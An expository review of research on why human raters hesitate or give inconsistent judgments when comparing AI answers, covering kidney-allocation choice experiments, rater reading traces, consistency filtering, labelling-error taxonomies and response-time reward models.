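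The next two explanations depend on how good the options are as well as on the gap between them. Suppose both patients become one point more deserving. The odds of flipping the coin rather than choosing A rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, if people hesitate because both options are good, and fall by the same factor if they hesitate because both are bad. Earlier research offers reasons for both kinds of hesitation. Shoppers may refuse to choose when no product is good enough, and people facing two highly valued options may avoid choosing because giving one up is painful.

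Only the last account is about conflict. It compares the patients feature by feature, and a negative "smallest advantage" means that A is worse than B on at least one feature. The medicine question shows how this differs from closeness. For the torn rater, answer A is better on frankness by 2 and worse on safety by 1.8, so A's smallest advantage is −1.8 and B's is −2. In an ordinary close call, A might be better by 0.1 on both. The total gap is 0.2 in each case, so the closeness account, with λ set to 1, predicts that a rater will decline to choose 57% of the time on either pair. The conflict account, with λ set to 0, predicts 77% for the torn rater and 33% for the close call. A developer would therefore need this kind of account to find value conflicts.

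Its predictions were the worst of the five. The table below shows the average probability that each account gave to the answers people actually chose (a geometric average, calculated from the published scores). Giving the three answers equal probability would score 33%. The neural network is a general-purpose predictor with no theory of indecision.

| Account | Best predictor for | Individuals | Group of 20 | Wider population |
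|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close | 29 of 106 people | 43% | 41% | 42% |
| Too far apart | 11 | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Both bad | 8 | 41% | 39% | 37% |
| Both good | 22 | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| Conflict between features | 0 | 39% | 34% | 35% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% | 21% | 46% |

A standard choice model and a random one were best for the remaining six people. For the "group of 20", the researchers predicted further answers from the same 20 people. For the "wider population", they trained on 100 people and also predicted the answers of people they had not trained on. Closeness was the best simple account for the most individuals and for the wider population. The "both good" account had a slightly better median individual score and was the best single account for the group of 20, where a mixture of two accounts did equally well.

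### Does the best account identify value conflict?

The closeness account summarizes the data slightly better than its rivals. It can't distinguish a rater torn between values from one facing an ordinary close call, because it depends only on whether a person's reasons add up to a small total. None of the five accounts represents a person who lacks a fact.

The failure of the conflict account doesn't show that conflict is rare. The account had to predict both which patient people chose and when they flipped the coin, and it used the smallest advantage for both. People don't seem to choose that way. Among participants who had no coin, the account gave their actual choices an average probability of 56%, compared with 63% for the closeness account, so its rule for picking a patient is poor even when hesitation is not an option. The rule is also very strict, because one patient is better on all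 three features in only about one in eight random pairs. A fairer test would predict the choice from total value and make the coin more attractive as the advantages on each side grow. McElfresh and colleagues describe their version as one example of a conflict model.

The forced choices contain hardly any information about why people hesitate. The "too close" and "too far apart" accounts make opposite predictions about when people are unsure, yet each gave the forced answers an average probability of 63%, so a developer with only forced choices could not tell which was right.

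There is better evidence that many coin flips had nothing to do with conflicting features. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reused fourteen of the pairs from the first experiment and notes that the patients in nine of them differed on only one feature. Even if the other pairs attracted the most coin flips, at least 40% of all flips must have come from these nine. But a person can be torn even when the listed features don't conflict. Someone might think lighter drinking favours patient A, and also that it is wrong to ration kidneys by how much people drink. No model given only age, drinking and dependents can represent that second belief.

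In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how close people found a choice without offering them a coin flip. They showed people the same pairs of kidney patients repeatedly. The analysis of their larger study covered 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs, and 1% of the time or less on three uncontroversial ones. On the controversial pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair).

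The amount of information doesn't explain this. The patients in one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as they did in every controversial pair, and people were still 99% consistent. On the controversial pairs, the gap in value that Boerstler and colleagues estimated from all of a person's answers correlated at 0.43 with that person's consistency. Those answers included the ones to the repeated pairs, so the two measures were not fully independent. The result favours closeness in value over reading effort as an explanation, but because the gap is again a weighted sum, it doesn't distinguish people who are torn from people who barely care.

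### What people say made the choice hard

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the American public online between January and July 2024. Each person first said which facts about a patient should count, then explained three choices between patients. For the first choice, the interviewers set two features that the person had called relevant against each other. The other two pairs of patients came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where people had often changed their answers to those pairs.

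Conflicts between values made the choices harder. Participants wanted the kidney to go to the patient who would gain the most years of life, but also to the one who needed it most urgently. Some thought it mattered that a patient had children, but worried that this was unfair to people without any. One participant chose a patient with a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longest.

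Six of the twenty interviewees expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments, and some of them said more information might change their answer. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. Because the sample is so small, the true share of similar interviewees who would change their minds could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

One of these changes shows how hard it is to separate facts from values. A participant had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter. While comparing two patients, the participant began to treat those hours as a sign of quality of life and gave them weight. A model of the choices would represent this as a change in values, but the participant may have cared about quality of life all along and only then noticed that working hours might indicate it.

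Weights also changed from one pair to the next. One participant gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second, and explained that the patients in the third pair were more alike in other respects. This rule is consistent, but a model with a single fixed weight for waiting time would treat the change as noise. Most participants thought weighing features described their approach well, but they could say only which features counted for more, not by how much.

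Their requests for information are harder to interpret. Four participants said they needed to know more, and at least one said so after scoring both patients equally. That person may have lacked an important fact or wanted something to break the tie. The students who postponed enrolling in a course even when they already knew who would teach it give us a reason not to take such requests at face value.

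### How far to trust the reasons people give

Keswani and colleagues also found that many participants confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. Participants' comments on particular pairs were more informative than their general descriptions. A rating project should therefore ask raters to explain any hesitation right after the comparison, not in a survey at the end of the week.

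A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), compared people's descriptions of their choices with the choices themselves. In it, 404 people judged kidney pairs in three to five sessions, and those who completed all five then rated how much each feature had influenced them. The study compared these ratings with the influence that a statistical model inferred from their choices. The mismatch was largest among people who had answered most consistently, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). These people relied on few features but reported that more mattered. Consistent raters may therefore describe a more balanced judgment than the one they made, and mention a conflict that had little effect on their choice.

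People can also be sure of an answer they later reverse. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice in a window before it counted. They went back instead of confirming less than 2% of the time on any repeated pair, including the controversial ones, where they departed from their usual answer at least six times as often. A confirmation step catches slips, but it would miss most of this inconsistency.

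A developer can test a rater's stated confidence against accuracy only when the question has a right answer. For example, the developer can ask her whether stopping the medicine suddenly is dangerous and how sure she is, then check both against a pharmacist's answer. If she is confident that candour matters more than caution, the developer can only check whether she makes the same choice again. The factual check also matters for raters who don't hesitate, because someone who is confidently wrong about the danger won't report a lack of knowledge.

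### Language models and the coin

A model that imitates people's choices might also learn when people hesitate. Dickerson and colleagues gave the fourteen reused kidney pairs to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All nine are older than today's leading systems. Each model answered all of the pairs 60 times. Under forced choice, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from the eight models with published figures. When the coin was available, the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people.

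The researchers then replaced "flip a coin" with more specific answers: both patients deserved the kidney, neither did, the patients were too similar, or the model needed more information. The models still almost always chose a patient, though the wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These answers resemble the separate buttons that would help with human raters, but the experiment offered them only to models. It shows that a model's firm answer isn't evidence that people would find the choice easy.

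Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, made models choose the coin flip more often. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people who had been allowed to flip the coin, then tested the models on each person's other ten answers. Before fine-tuning, none of the models chose the coin, and they predicted 41% to 46% of the human answers correctly. Afterwards they chose it often and predicted 56% to 66% correctly. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, did about as well as a small neural network trained only on the kidney data.

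The fine-tuned models had learned to flip the coin, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. If people in this experiment flipped the coin 30% of the time, as in the first one, a model that flipped at random would be wrong on 70% of its flips, so the fine-tuned models may have done only slightly better than chance.

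Prediction is difficult partly because the training examples described the two patients but not the person judging them. When one participant is torn and another is certain about the same pair, no model could predict both responses from the pair alone. The single coin option adds another problem because it puts the same training label on an ordinary close call, a conflict of values and a wish for more facts.

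### Separate answers for separate reasons

Economists have tried to separate some of these reasons by changing what people know. They say that a person has *incomplete preferences* if she neither ranks one option above the other nor considers them equal. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) looked for such preferences in choices between money gambles, and paid participants according to the preferences estimated from their choices. They found incomplete preferences in 39% of participants. These were about as common among people who were certain of their beliefs, and when the odds were objective. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore attribute most of the incompleteness to imprecise tastes rather than to uncertainty about the odds, which would be a kind of missing knowledge.

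Of these experiments, this one comes closest to giving an uninformed rater the missing fact and checking whether he still hesitates. It suggests that much indecision would remain even if raters had the facts. But not knowing how much risk to accept for a larger prize is a mild difficulty compared with a tragic choice between two sacred values, so the result may not apply to conflicts between candour and safety.

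Other work in economics is less settled on why people cannot decide. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the participants behaved as if their preferences were incomplete because they found several sets of odds plausible. Neither mistakes nor simple indifference could explain the pattern. Karni and Vierø propose payment schemes that would measure incompleteness in beliefs and in tastes separately.

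Experiments can also detect indifference without a "cannot decide" button. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants could choose more than one item from a menu. They might later return to one of their menus to make a final choice, and they lost money if they then wanted something they had not selected. This gave them a reason to select every option they might want.

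Patients who fill in the Decisional Conflict Scale already report missing facts and unclear values separately, but the two scores tend to move together, as they did among the men with prostate cancer. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of pregnant women who had decided about a scan, compared 455 who had made an informed choice with 376 who had not. On a scale where higher scores mean more difficulty, the median scores for feeling uninformed and for being unclear about values were both 16.7 in the first group and both 25.0 in the second.

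Experiments with decision aids, which explain a patient's options, offer a cleaner test because the researchers control who gets the information. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* pooled six comparisons of the aids with usual care and found that the aids reduced the feeling of being uninformed by 4.9 points out of 100. Across eight comparisons, the total score for patients' reported difficulty fell by 3.2 points, which is a small change.

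A rating form could offer separate buttons for "there is no real difference", "I would need to know something", "both matter and I can't rank them" and "the answers are too hard to compare". Raters will sometimes press the wrong one, so the developer should test a sample of their reports. Making one answer slightly clearer should settle the choice for a rater who reported no real difference, but not for one who is torn between candour and safety. A rater who asks for a fact should receive it and judge the pair again. If he still can't choose, the missing fact was not the only reason he couldn't decide.

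## Studies of people at work labelling text and AI answers

Most rating projects record which answer a rater chose but give raters no way to explain why they hesitated. Researchers have therefore looked for clues in how raters move through a text, how long they take, and whether they give the same answer when asked again.

### Watching raters read

For PreferRead, the data set behind *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people each chose the more helpful answer in ten pairs of chatbot answers. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The text was blurry except under the mouse pointer, so the software could record which words a person read, in what order and for how long.

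In 54% of trials, people re-read the prompt or an answer. In 38% of trials they re-read the answer they went on to choose, and in 25% they re-read the one they rejected. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, so much of the re-reading may have been a final check on a choice they had nearly made. People re-read no more often when the two answers were similar in meaning, so difficulty telling similar texts apart doesn't seem to explain the re-reading.

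Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers compared reading behaviour between raters who agreed and raters who disagreed.

| Behaviour | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | More common | Less common | χ² = 11.25, p = 0.001 |
| Going back and forth between the two answers | Less common | More common | χ² = 9.42, p = 0.002 |
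| Moves between prompt and answers | 2.42 | 2.56 | p = 0.001 |
| Reading time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds | p = 0.006 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% | p = 0.68 |

These differences are statistically reliable but very small. If each χ² test covered about 3,000 judgments, the first two rows correspond to correlations of about 0.06. The difference in the number of moves is about a seventh of a standard deviation. If we picked one rater who disagreed and one who agreed, the first would have made more moves only about 54% of the time. A developer could not use differences this small to identify individual hesitant raters.

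The researchers call their interpretations of each behaviour "plausible", and often give more than one. Going back and forth between the answers could reflect strong indecision or a cautious way of working, and reading few words could reflect carelessness or an easy choice. They also warn that uncovering text with a mouse is less natural than ordinary reading and may place extra demands on people. They suggest that developers flag repeated re-readers as possibly unsure, but this fits poorly with their own data, in which re-reading went with higher agreement. Going back and forth between the answers would be a better flag.

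PreferRead is also poorly suited to studying value conflict. Its pairs came from the helpfulness part of an older data set, so few of them are likely to have involved a conflict between candour and someone's safety. After each choice, people picked a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. The list had no option for someone who saw reasons to prefer each answer.

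People skipped more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose (about 22 compared with 16), and most of the skipped words were near the end. This result bears on task difficulty because a rater who compares two long texts about a medicine might stop before she reaches the one sentence that differs. She would then choose quickly and show no hesitation, although the length of the texts had kept her from seeing what mattered to her.

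### Decision times in ordinary labelling projects

Decision times recorded outside the laboratory are noisy. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used timing data from a project in which three people scored each conversation for an educational assessment. The median decision took 4.1 seconds, but the longest lasted more than 24 hours, probably because someone had left the page open. Individual raters' typical times ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. The researchers therefore capped extreme values and took the median of the three raters' times for each decision.

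After this cleaning, raters took longer on decisions they split two to one than on unanimous ones, by 0.93 standard deviations, which is a large difference for this kind of research. But response time and disagreement correlated at only 0.32, so each accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. Together, the two figures imply that raters split on about one decision in six. If response times followed a bell curve, a developer who selected the slowest sixth of decisions would find that about 40% of them were split.

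*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found no such link in the timestamps of people who labelled the sentiment of tweets. The typical gap between one label and the next was almost identical for tweets on which raters agreed and tweets on which they didn't. Agreement varied instead with how far apart in time different people labelled the same tweet. When they all labelled it within a minute, agreement was almost perfect (a kappa of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When more than a day separated them, kappa was 0.33 lower.

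The content of the tweets doesn't easily explain this pattern. The researchers point to academic pressure, which led people to spread later batches over many days. In one late batch, the first and last labels on a tweet were more than 20 days apart on average. People who label the same tweet within a minute might also be working side by side and discussing it, which would raise agreement too. Either way, someone who looked only at the labels could mistake a scheduling problem for difficult tweets.

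Both projects compared agreement with time, but agreement is itself hard to interpret. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) examined how people label events in ambiguous videos when they start from labels suggested by AI. The researchers caution that any rise in agreement could be good or bad, because the suggestions might remove arbitrary differences in where people mark the start of an event or suppress real differences in how people see it.

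### When raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently individual people scored similar items in two data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Both used a scale of about 100 points. The researchers looked for pairs of closely matching items scored by the same person, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

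These figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same prompt and the same answer, and in 44 of those the answer also came from the same AI model. In about half of the pairs, the answers differed, so people may have had a reason to prefer one.

In PluriHarms, nobody scored the same request twice. The 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar requests, and the researchers expected a difference in four of the pairs. For example, one request asked how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about pupils. People scored the broader request 23 points higher on average, which is a sensible distinction rather than an inconsistency.

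The other three pairs were meant to be equivalent, and they offer a fairer test. On these, 12.5% of comparisons differed by 16 to 30 points and 16.7% by more than 30. Large differences were much more common for some subjects than for others:

| Pair of equivalent requests | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|
| Public facts about executives at a bank | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 22.2% |
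| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% |

One person gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to *constructed preferences*, judgments people form on the spot from whatever stands out in the wording. Missing knowledge is at least as plausible an explanation. One request was about overriding "boron control systems" and the other about manipulating "boron levels", and a person has to know something about reactors to see that these are equally dangerous. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters may lack the expertise to judge such content, and they call the resulting ratings non-attitudes. The two scores could therefore fit either category, and neither category is meant for someone who knows what they value but lacks a fact.

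### Sorting 44 contradictions by cause

To find the causes of the inconsistencies, the researchers examined the 44 cases in PRISM where a rater's scores for an identical prompt and answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They described each case by the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different standards of quality might conflict, and whether someone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They then judged the cause from these descriptions.

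| Assigned cause | Cases | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A reply to "Hello" that scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

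The greeting is a persuasive example, since it is hard to think of a value that would lead a rater to give the same polite reply 10 points on one occasion and 100 on another. But the researchers inferred what the rater was thinking from the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases that involved opinions, contested values or requests for a piece of work.

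Ghafouri and colleagues treat this strong association as evidence that their categories are meaningful. They say that content informed the sorting without determining it. But they classified cases as non-attitudes partly because the content gave nobody a plausible basis for a preference, so a strong association was likely from the start.

A person can also lack an opinion on a subject that divides other people, as Converse concluded about political questions. Someone who had never thought about Kanye West could have rated the neutral reply 87 one day and 54 another, and so could someone torn between valuing balance and valuing directness. The sorting puts both people among the constructed preferences because it is based only on the content of the exchange.

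Ghafouri and colleagues have no separate category for missing knowledge. Seven of their 25 non-attitudes concerned factual questions. One rater scored the same correct answer 89 and then 15. The question was whether it is permissible to bury a geocache, a container that other people find using satellite navigation. The researchers saw no flaw in the answer that could explain the gap. But a rater could clearly prefer accurate answers and still be unable to tell that this one was accurate, because he didn't know the rules of geocaching.

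The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They write that other people might classify borderline cases differently, and that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical behaviour. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, they also can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. If the 44 cases were a random sample of inconsistent ratings, the true share of non-attitudes among such ratings could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%.

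### Other reasons for a changed answer

Studies in which people labelled the same material twice show other ways a changed answer can arise. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people scored ambiguous pictures of events, and some did so again five months later. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, compared with about 0.67 between different people. The researchers concluded that some of the disagreement between two raters would occur even if one person had given both scores. Abercrombie and colleagues found a similar pattern with text.

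For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored how subjective 250 texts were and later scored them again. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, but with their own first scores at only 0.58 and 0.42. They may have come to understand the scale in the same way. If so, the early inconsistency came from an unfamiliar task and is weak evidence about their values.

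In other cases, the format of the labels may cause the trouble. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) followed one person who divided ancient Sumerian texts into passages and labelled the function of each, then repeated the work months later. The changed labels didn't cluster in a few hard passages. In two of the texts, the person found much the same sequence of functions each time, but often began a function one passage earlier or later. A simple count of matching labels would make them look erratic, although their reading of those texts had changed very little.

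Raters who compare AI answers decide where "slightly better" becomes "much better", although they don't mark boundaries in a text. If that dividing line shifts from one day to the next, a rater could change many ratings without changing their mind about the answers.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half, and a rater's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm score. The researchers conclude that inconsistent ratings make the results more lenient, as well as adding random noise.

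The conclusion depends on how they measured inconsistency. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so they grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = (variance of a rater's scores within a theme) / (average variance of equally many of that rater's scores, picked at random)

A ratio near 0 means the rater scored everything in the theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means scores within the theme varied as much as scores in a random selection. Ghafouri and colleagues read a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

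Suppose a man and a woman score the same five requests about privacy. He gives all five a score of 80, so his ratio is 0. She gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which have a variance of 1,000. If random selections of her scores have the same variance, her ratio is 1. The filter would remove her and keep him, even though the requests might range from a harmless question about public records to a plan for stalking someone, and she might give the same scores next week.

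"Consistent" raters may score requests as more harmful for a less worrying reason. People who consider a whole subject off limits give every request about it a high score, while people who judge each request on its merits give a mix of scores. If so, the filter favours strict rules over case-by-case judgment, and passing it is weak evidence that a rater has real preferences.

In the researchers' statistical model, inconsistency seemed to depend more on the theme than on the rater. They analysed 2,216 combinations of rater and theme from 97 people. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation that the raters' characteristics did not explain, and stable differences between raters for only about a tenth. Age, education, politics, personality and the other characteristics they tested predicted almost nothing. Removing raters therefore does little about the main source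 of the inconsistency. It would make more sense to find out what makes the themes with high ratios hard to judge.

Filtering out the less consistent half of the raters would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because the 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves. To see how verdicts change in small groups, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random. Compared with groups drawn from everyone, groups of consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 requests, but groups of inconsistent raters also reversed it on 11. A fair benchmark would be the number of reversals after dropping half of the raters at random. The figures show that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but not that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering would produce better reward models.

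A filter that used true repeats would avoid the problem with themes, but it would still remove torn raters along with uninformed ones. A rater torn between candour and caution might choose the frank answer 60% of the time. If her choices on different days are independent, she will match her earlier answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone who picks at random will do so 50% of the time. A researcher would need almost 10,000 repeated comparisons from each of them to tell these rates apart reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which is enough to find people who are unstable but far too few to find out why. They note in an appendix that repeats alone can't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

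Filtering raters for consistency could bias the results by removing those who are torn. On the medicine question, people who see the case for both answers are likely to waver, while people who consider only safety, or only frankness, are not. The filter would leave hardly anyone who recognised the trade-off.

### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that better statistics could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating each rater's reliability separately. They accept that such methods exist, but argue that different kinds of unreliable answer need different treatment. In their view, developers should discard an answer that contains no information about a person's values, but should reword the question if the answer depends on its wording. This is a good argument for knowing the cause of each inconsistency. It also makes the weakness of their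 sorting method more serious, because a wrong diagnosis would lead developers to discard answers that do reflect values.

Some errors are systematic and remain however many people rate each item. This answers another objection, that inconsistencies average out across many raters. For the reactor requests, raters gave one wording an average of 80 and the other 65, and a larger group would probably have reproduced the gap.

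They also argue against the objection that people were not paying attention, on the grounds that inconsistency varies with wording and content. But inattention could vary with content too, as people may well stop concentrating when they have to score the fifth greeting in a row.

The researchers also consider the cost of checking. In their example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items would add only $250, but the more informative checks cost more. Testing whether people respond differently to equivalent wordings adds 15% to 25% to the budget, and a full study with repeated sessions and interviews adds at least 50%.

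Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preferences still shape safety training, personalisation and evaluation, although some people expect human ratings to matter less as developers train AI on tasks with checkable answers. Some also doubt that the problem is common enough to affect finished models, and Ghafouri and colleagues concede that no one yet knows how common it is more widely or how it affects models.

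Some of their advice addresses the causes of hesitation better than filtering does, and would help a torn rater without excluding her. They suggest adding an "unsure" option, asking for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and telling raters how to weigh qualities that conflict.

### Five sources of labelling problems

Harvey and colleagues looked at labelling from the perspective of the people who run the projects. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on such projects, then proposed five sources of problems, each with its own remedies. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to the medicine question.

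| Source | What has gone wrong | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater didn't follow the instructions | Retrain raters, give feedback or remove them | The rater picks the shorter answer without reading either |
| Ambiguity | The instructions leave out something the rater needs | Improve the instructions or categories | The guidelines don't say whether "better" includes safety |
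| Impossibility | The item leaves out something the rater needs | Process the data again or remove the item | The prompt doesn't name the medicine |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values, beliefs or opinions | Improve the instructions or categories | The rater has to weigh candour against caution |
| Identity | The rater isn't the kind of person the project needs | Remove raters from outside the intended group | Someone lets an AI system do the rating |

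The scheme is useful because the wrong remedy can do harm. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected many raters' work and refused to pay them. This is unfair, and it can't fix a problem in the instructions. It may also teach raters to hide their doubts, since a rater who fears losing pay has good reason to guess what the others will say.

Missing knowledge and value conflict fit the scheme awkwardly. A conscientious layman who doesn't know whether stopping the medicine is dangerous has followed clear instructions on a complete item, so his problem doesn't belong under error, ambiguity or impossibility. It would belong under identity only if the project had wanted pharmacists. A rater torn between values falls under subjectivity, but so does a person with firm opinions that others reject.

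Ambiguity and subjectivity also have the same remedies. If a rater hesitated because the guidelines were unclear, better ones let her express a judgment she already had. Guidelines that put safety first also end the hesitation of a rater torn between safety and another value, but they do so by replacing her judgment with the project's. The developer may want this, but the data then no longer show how she would weigh the two values.

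Harvey and colleagues suggest asking raters to label items twice, which should separate ambiguity from subjectivity, and adding a "cannot be annotated" option, which should separate ambiguity from impossibility. But a rater who is torn may also label the same item differently the second time, and a manager who took this for ambiguity would rewrite guidelines that were already clear.

Few projects have checked whether raters agree with themselves. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported this check. One interviewee, asked about it, replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Another thought it especially important for subjective work, because people's understanding of a concept changes as they apply it. The ten interviewees were all researchers based in North America, so their accounts may not reflect the experience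 of people who label data for a living.

### Asking raters why they disagreed

Raters can also help to diagnose their own disagreements. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) collected Reddit comments in six languages and had three people describe what each comment implied, including whom it was about, whether it concerned their behaviour or their nature, and whether it was negative. The raters often gave different answers, so the researchers examined in detail 47 English comments on which all three people had agreed about the basic questions, including whether there was a toxic implication at all.

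The expert raters first reviewed their answers alongside the others', corrected their mistakes, and gave a reason for each remaining difference. The group then settled on one reason for each difference through voting and discussion. Finally, they turned each person's answers into a plain sentence, such as "Belgian police had negative behavior", and compared the sentences to see whether the reasons still made sense.

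| Explanation | Share of comments, by question | Share when all answers about a comment count together |
|---|---|---|
| No disagreement | 34% to 82% | 4% |
| Error by one or more raters | 2% to 21% | 6% |
| Different answers that are all correct | 0% to 38% | 32% |
| Different but valid interpretations | 0% to 19% | 36% |
| None of these | 0% to 15% | 22% |

Many apparent disagreements disappeared on inspection. One comment about the Turkish earthquake implied something about Muslim Turks, President Erdoğan and his government. Each rater had picked a different one of these implications as the main point but accepted the other two. They disagreed because the form required a single main implication. Raters who have to choose which answer is "better" overall could disagree for the same reason if one attends to accuracy and another to tone, even when both would agree that one answer is more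 accurate and the other is kinder.

The percentages don't show how reliably people can name a cause. The raters saw one another's answers and settled their differences together, so we can't tell how often two of them would have given the same explanation independently. People may also find it easier to call an answer a valid interpretation than to admit a mistake. The 47 comments, less than a tenth of the English set, were chosen because the raters already agreed about the basics, so the share of real disagreement is probably higher among the rest.

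Every explanation concerns a difference between people. None describes a person who saw two valid interpretations and could not decide between them, which is the main gap for the study of hesitation. The raters could have reported this when they reviewed their answers, and researchers could ask about it directly in a similar review.

### Causes that depend on the person

Most attempts to classify labelling problems assign a cause to each item. *Beyond Consensus* describes an earlier scheme of this kind, by Sandri and colleagues, which divides disagreements over offensive language into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the most common. But one rater hesitates over the medicine question because of a value conflict and another because of a lack of knowledge, so no single cause assigned to the question could be right for both.

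This may help explain why people who sort items by cause have trouble agreeing, as the two researchers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study did. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Shanshan Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S. and Barbara Plank argue that projects should preserve legitimate disagreement. They cite evidence that less than a quarter of the disagreement in two sets of AI comparisons was pure error, but they concede that telling error from legitimate variation is still hard in practice.

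Changing who does the rating is a more promising approach. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many of an AI system's labelling mistakes came from the difficulty of the task. They gave a small sample of items to two new people with relevant expertise, who used the same instructions as the AI and had no time limit. Expertise should reduce mistakes due to missing knowledge, and a small, unhurried task should reduce those due to fatigue. Xu and colleagues used the remaining mistakes to estimate the task's ambiguity, though they acknowledge that some could be random slips.

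Their formula for dividing up the AI's mistakes is harder to defend. If people make a certain kind of mistake at a rate h and the AI makes it at a rate m, they attribute this much of the AI's rate to the task:

task-driven mistakes = m × h / (h + m)

If people and the AI both make the mistake on 20% of items, the formula attributes 10 percentage points to the task and 10 to the AI. Equal rates could also mean that the task explains all of the AI's mistakes, so the even split is an assumption that the data can't confirm.

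A developer can use the experiment without the formula. Suppose ordinary raters keep changing their answers to the medicine question. The developer could give the same pairs to pharmacists, highlight the sentence that differs and allow plenty of time. If the pharmacists choose quickly and stick to their choices, the ordinary raters probably lacked either the facts or an easy way to compare the texts. Testing a second group of pharmacists without the highlighting would show which. If the pharmacists also waver, the most likely explanations are a value conflict, unclear guidelines or a close call. The developer should still ask the ordinary raters what they value, because pharmacists may put more weight on caution than the people who will use the chatbot.

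## Reward models trained on response times

Several research groups have tried to estimate how strongly raters prefer one answer over another from how long they take to choose. A record of choices alone doesn't include the strength of a preference. These groups treat a slow choice as a sign of a weak preference and train the reward model to give the two answers similar scores. Most use the drift-diffusion model, which represents a weak preference as a drift close to zero.

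### Dividing choices by time

In the drift-diffusion model, a rater's average evidence when she answers equals her drift multiplied by her average decision time. If a choice of answer A counts as +1, a choice of B counts as −1, and her thresholds are also +1 and −1, that average evidence is simply her average choice. Therefore

drift = average choice / average decision time

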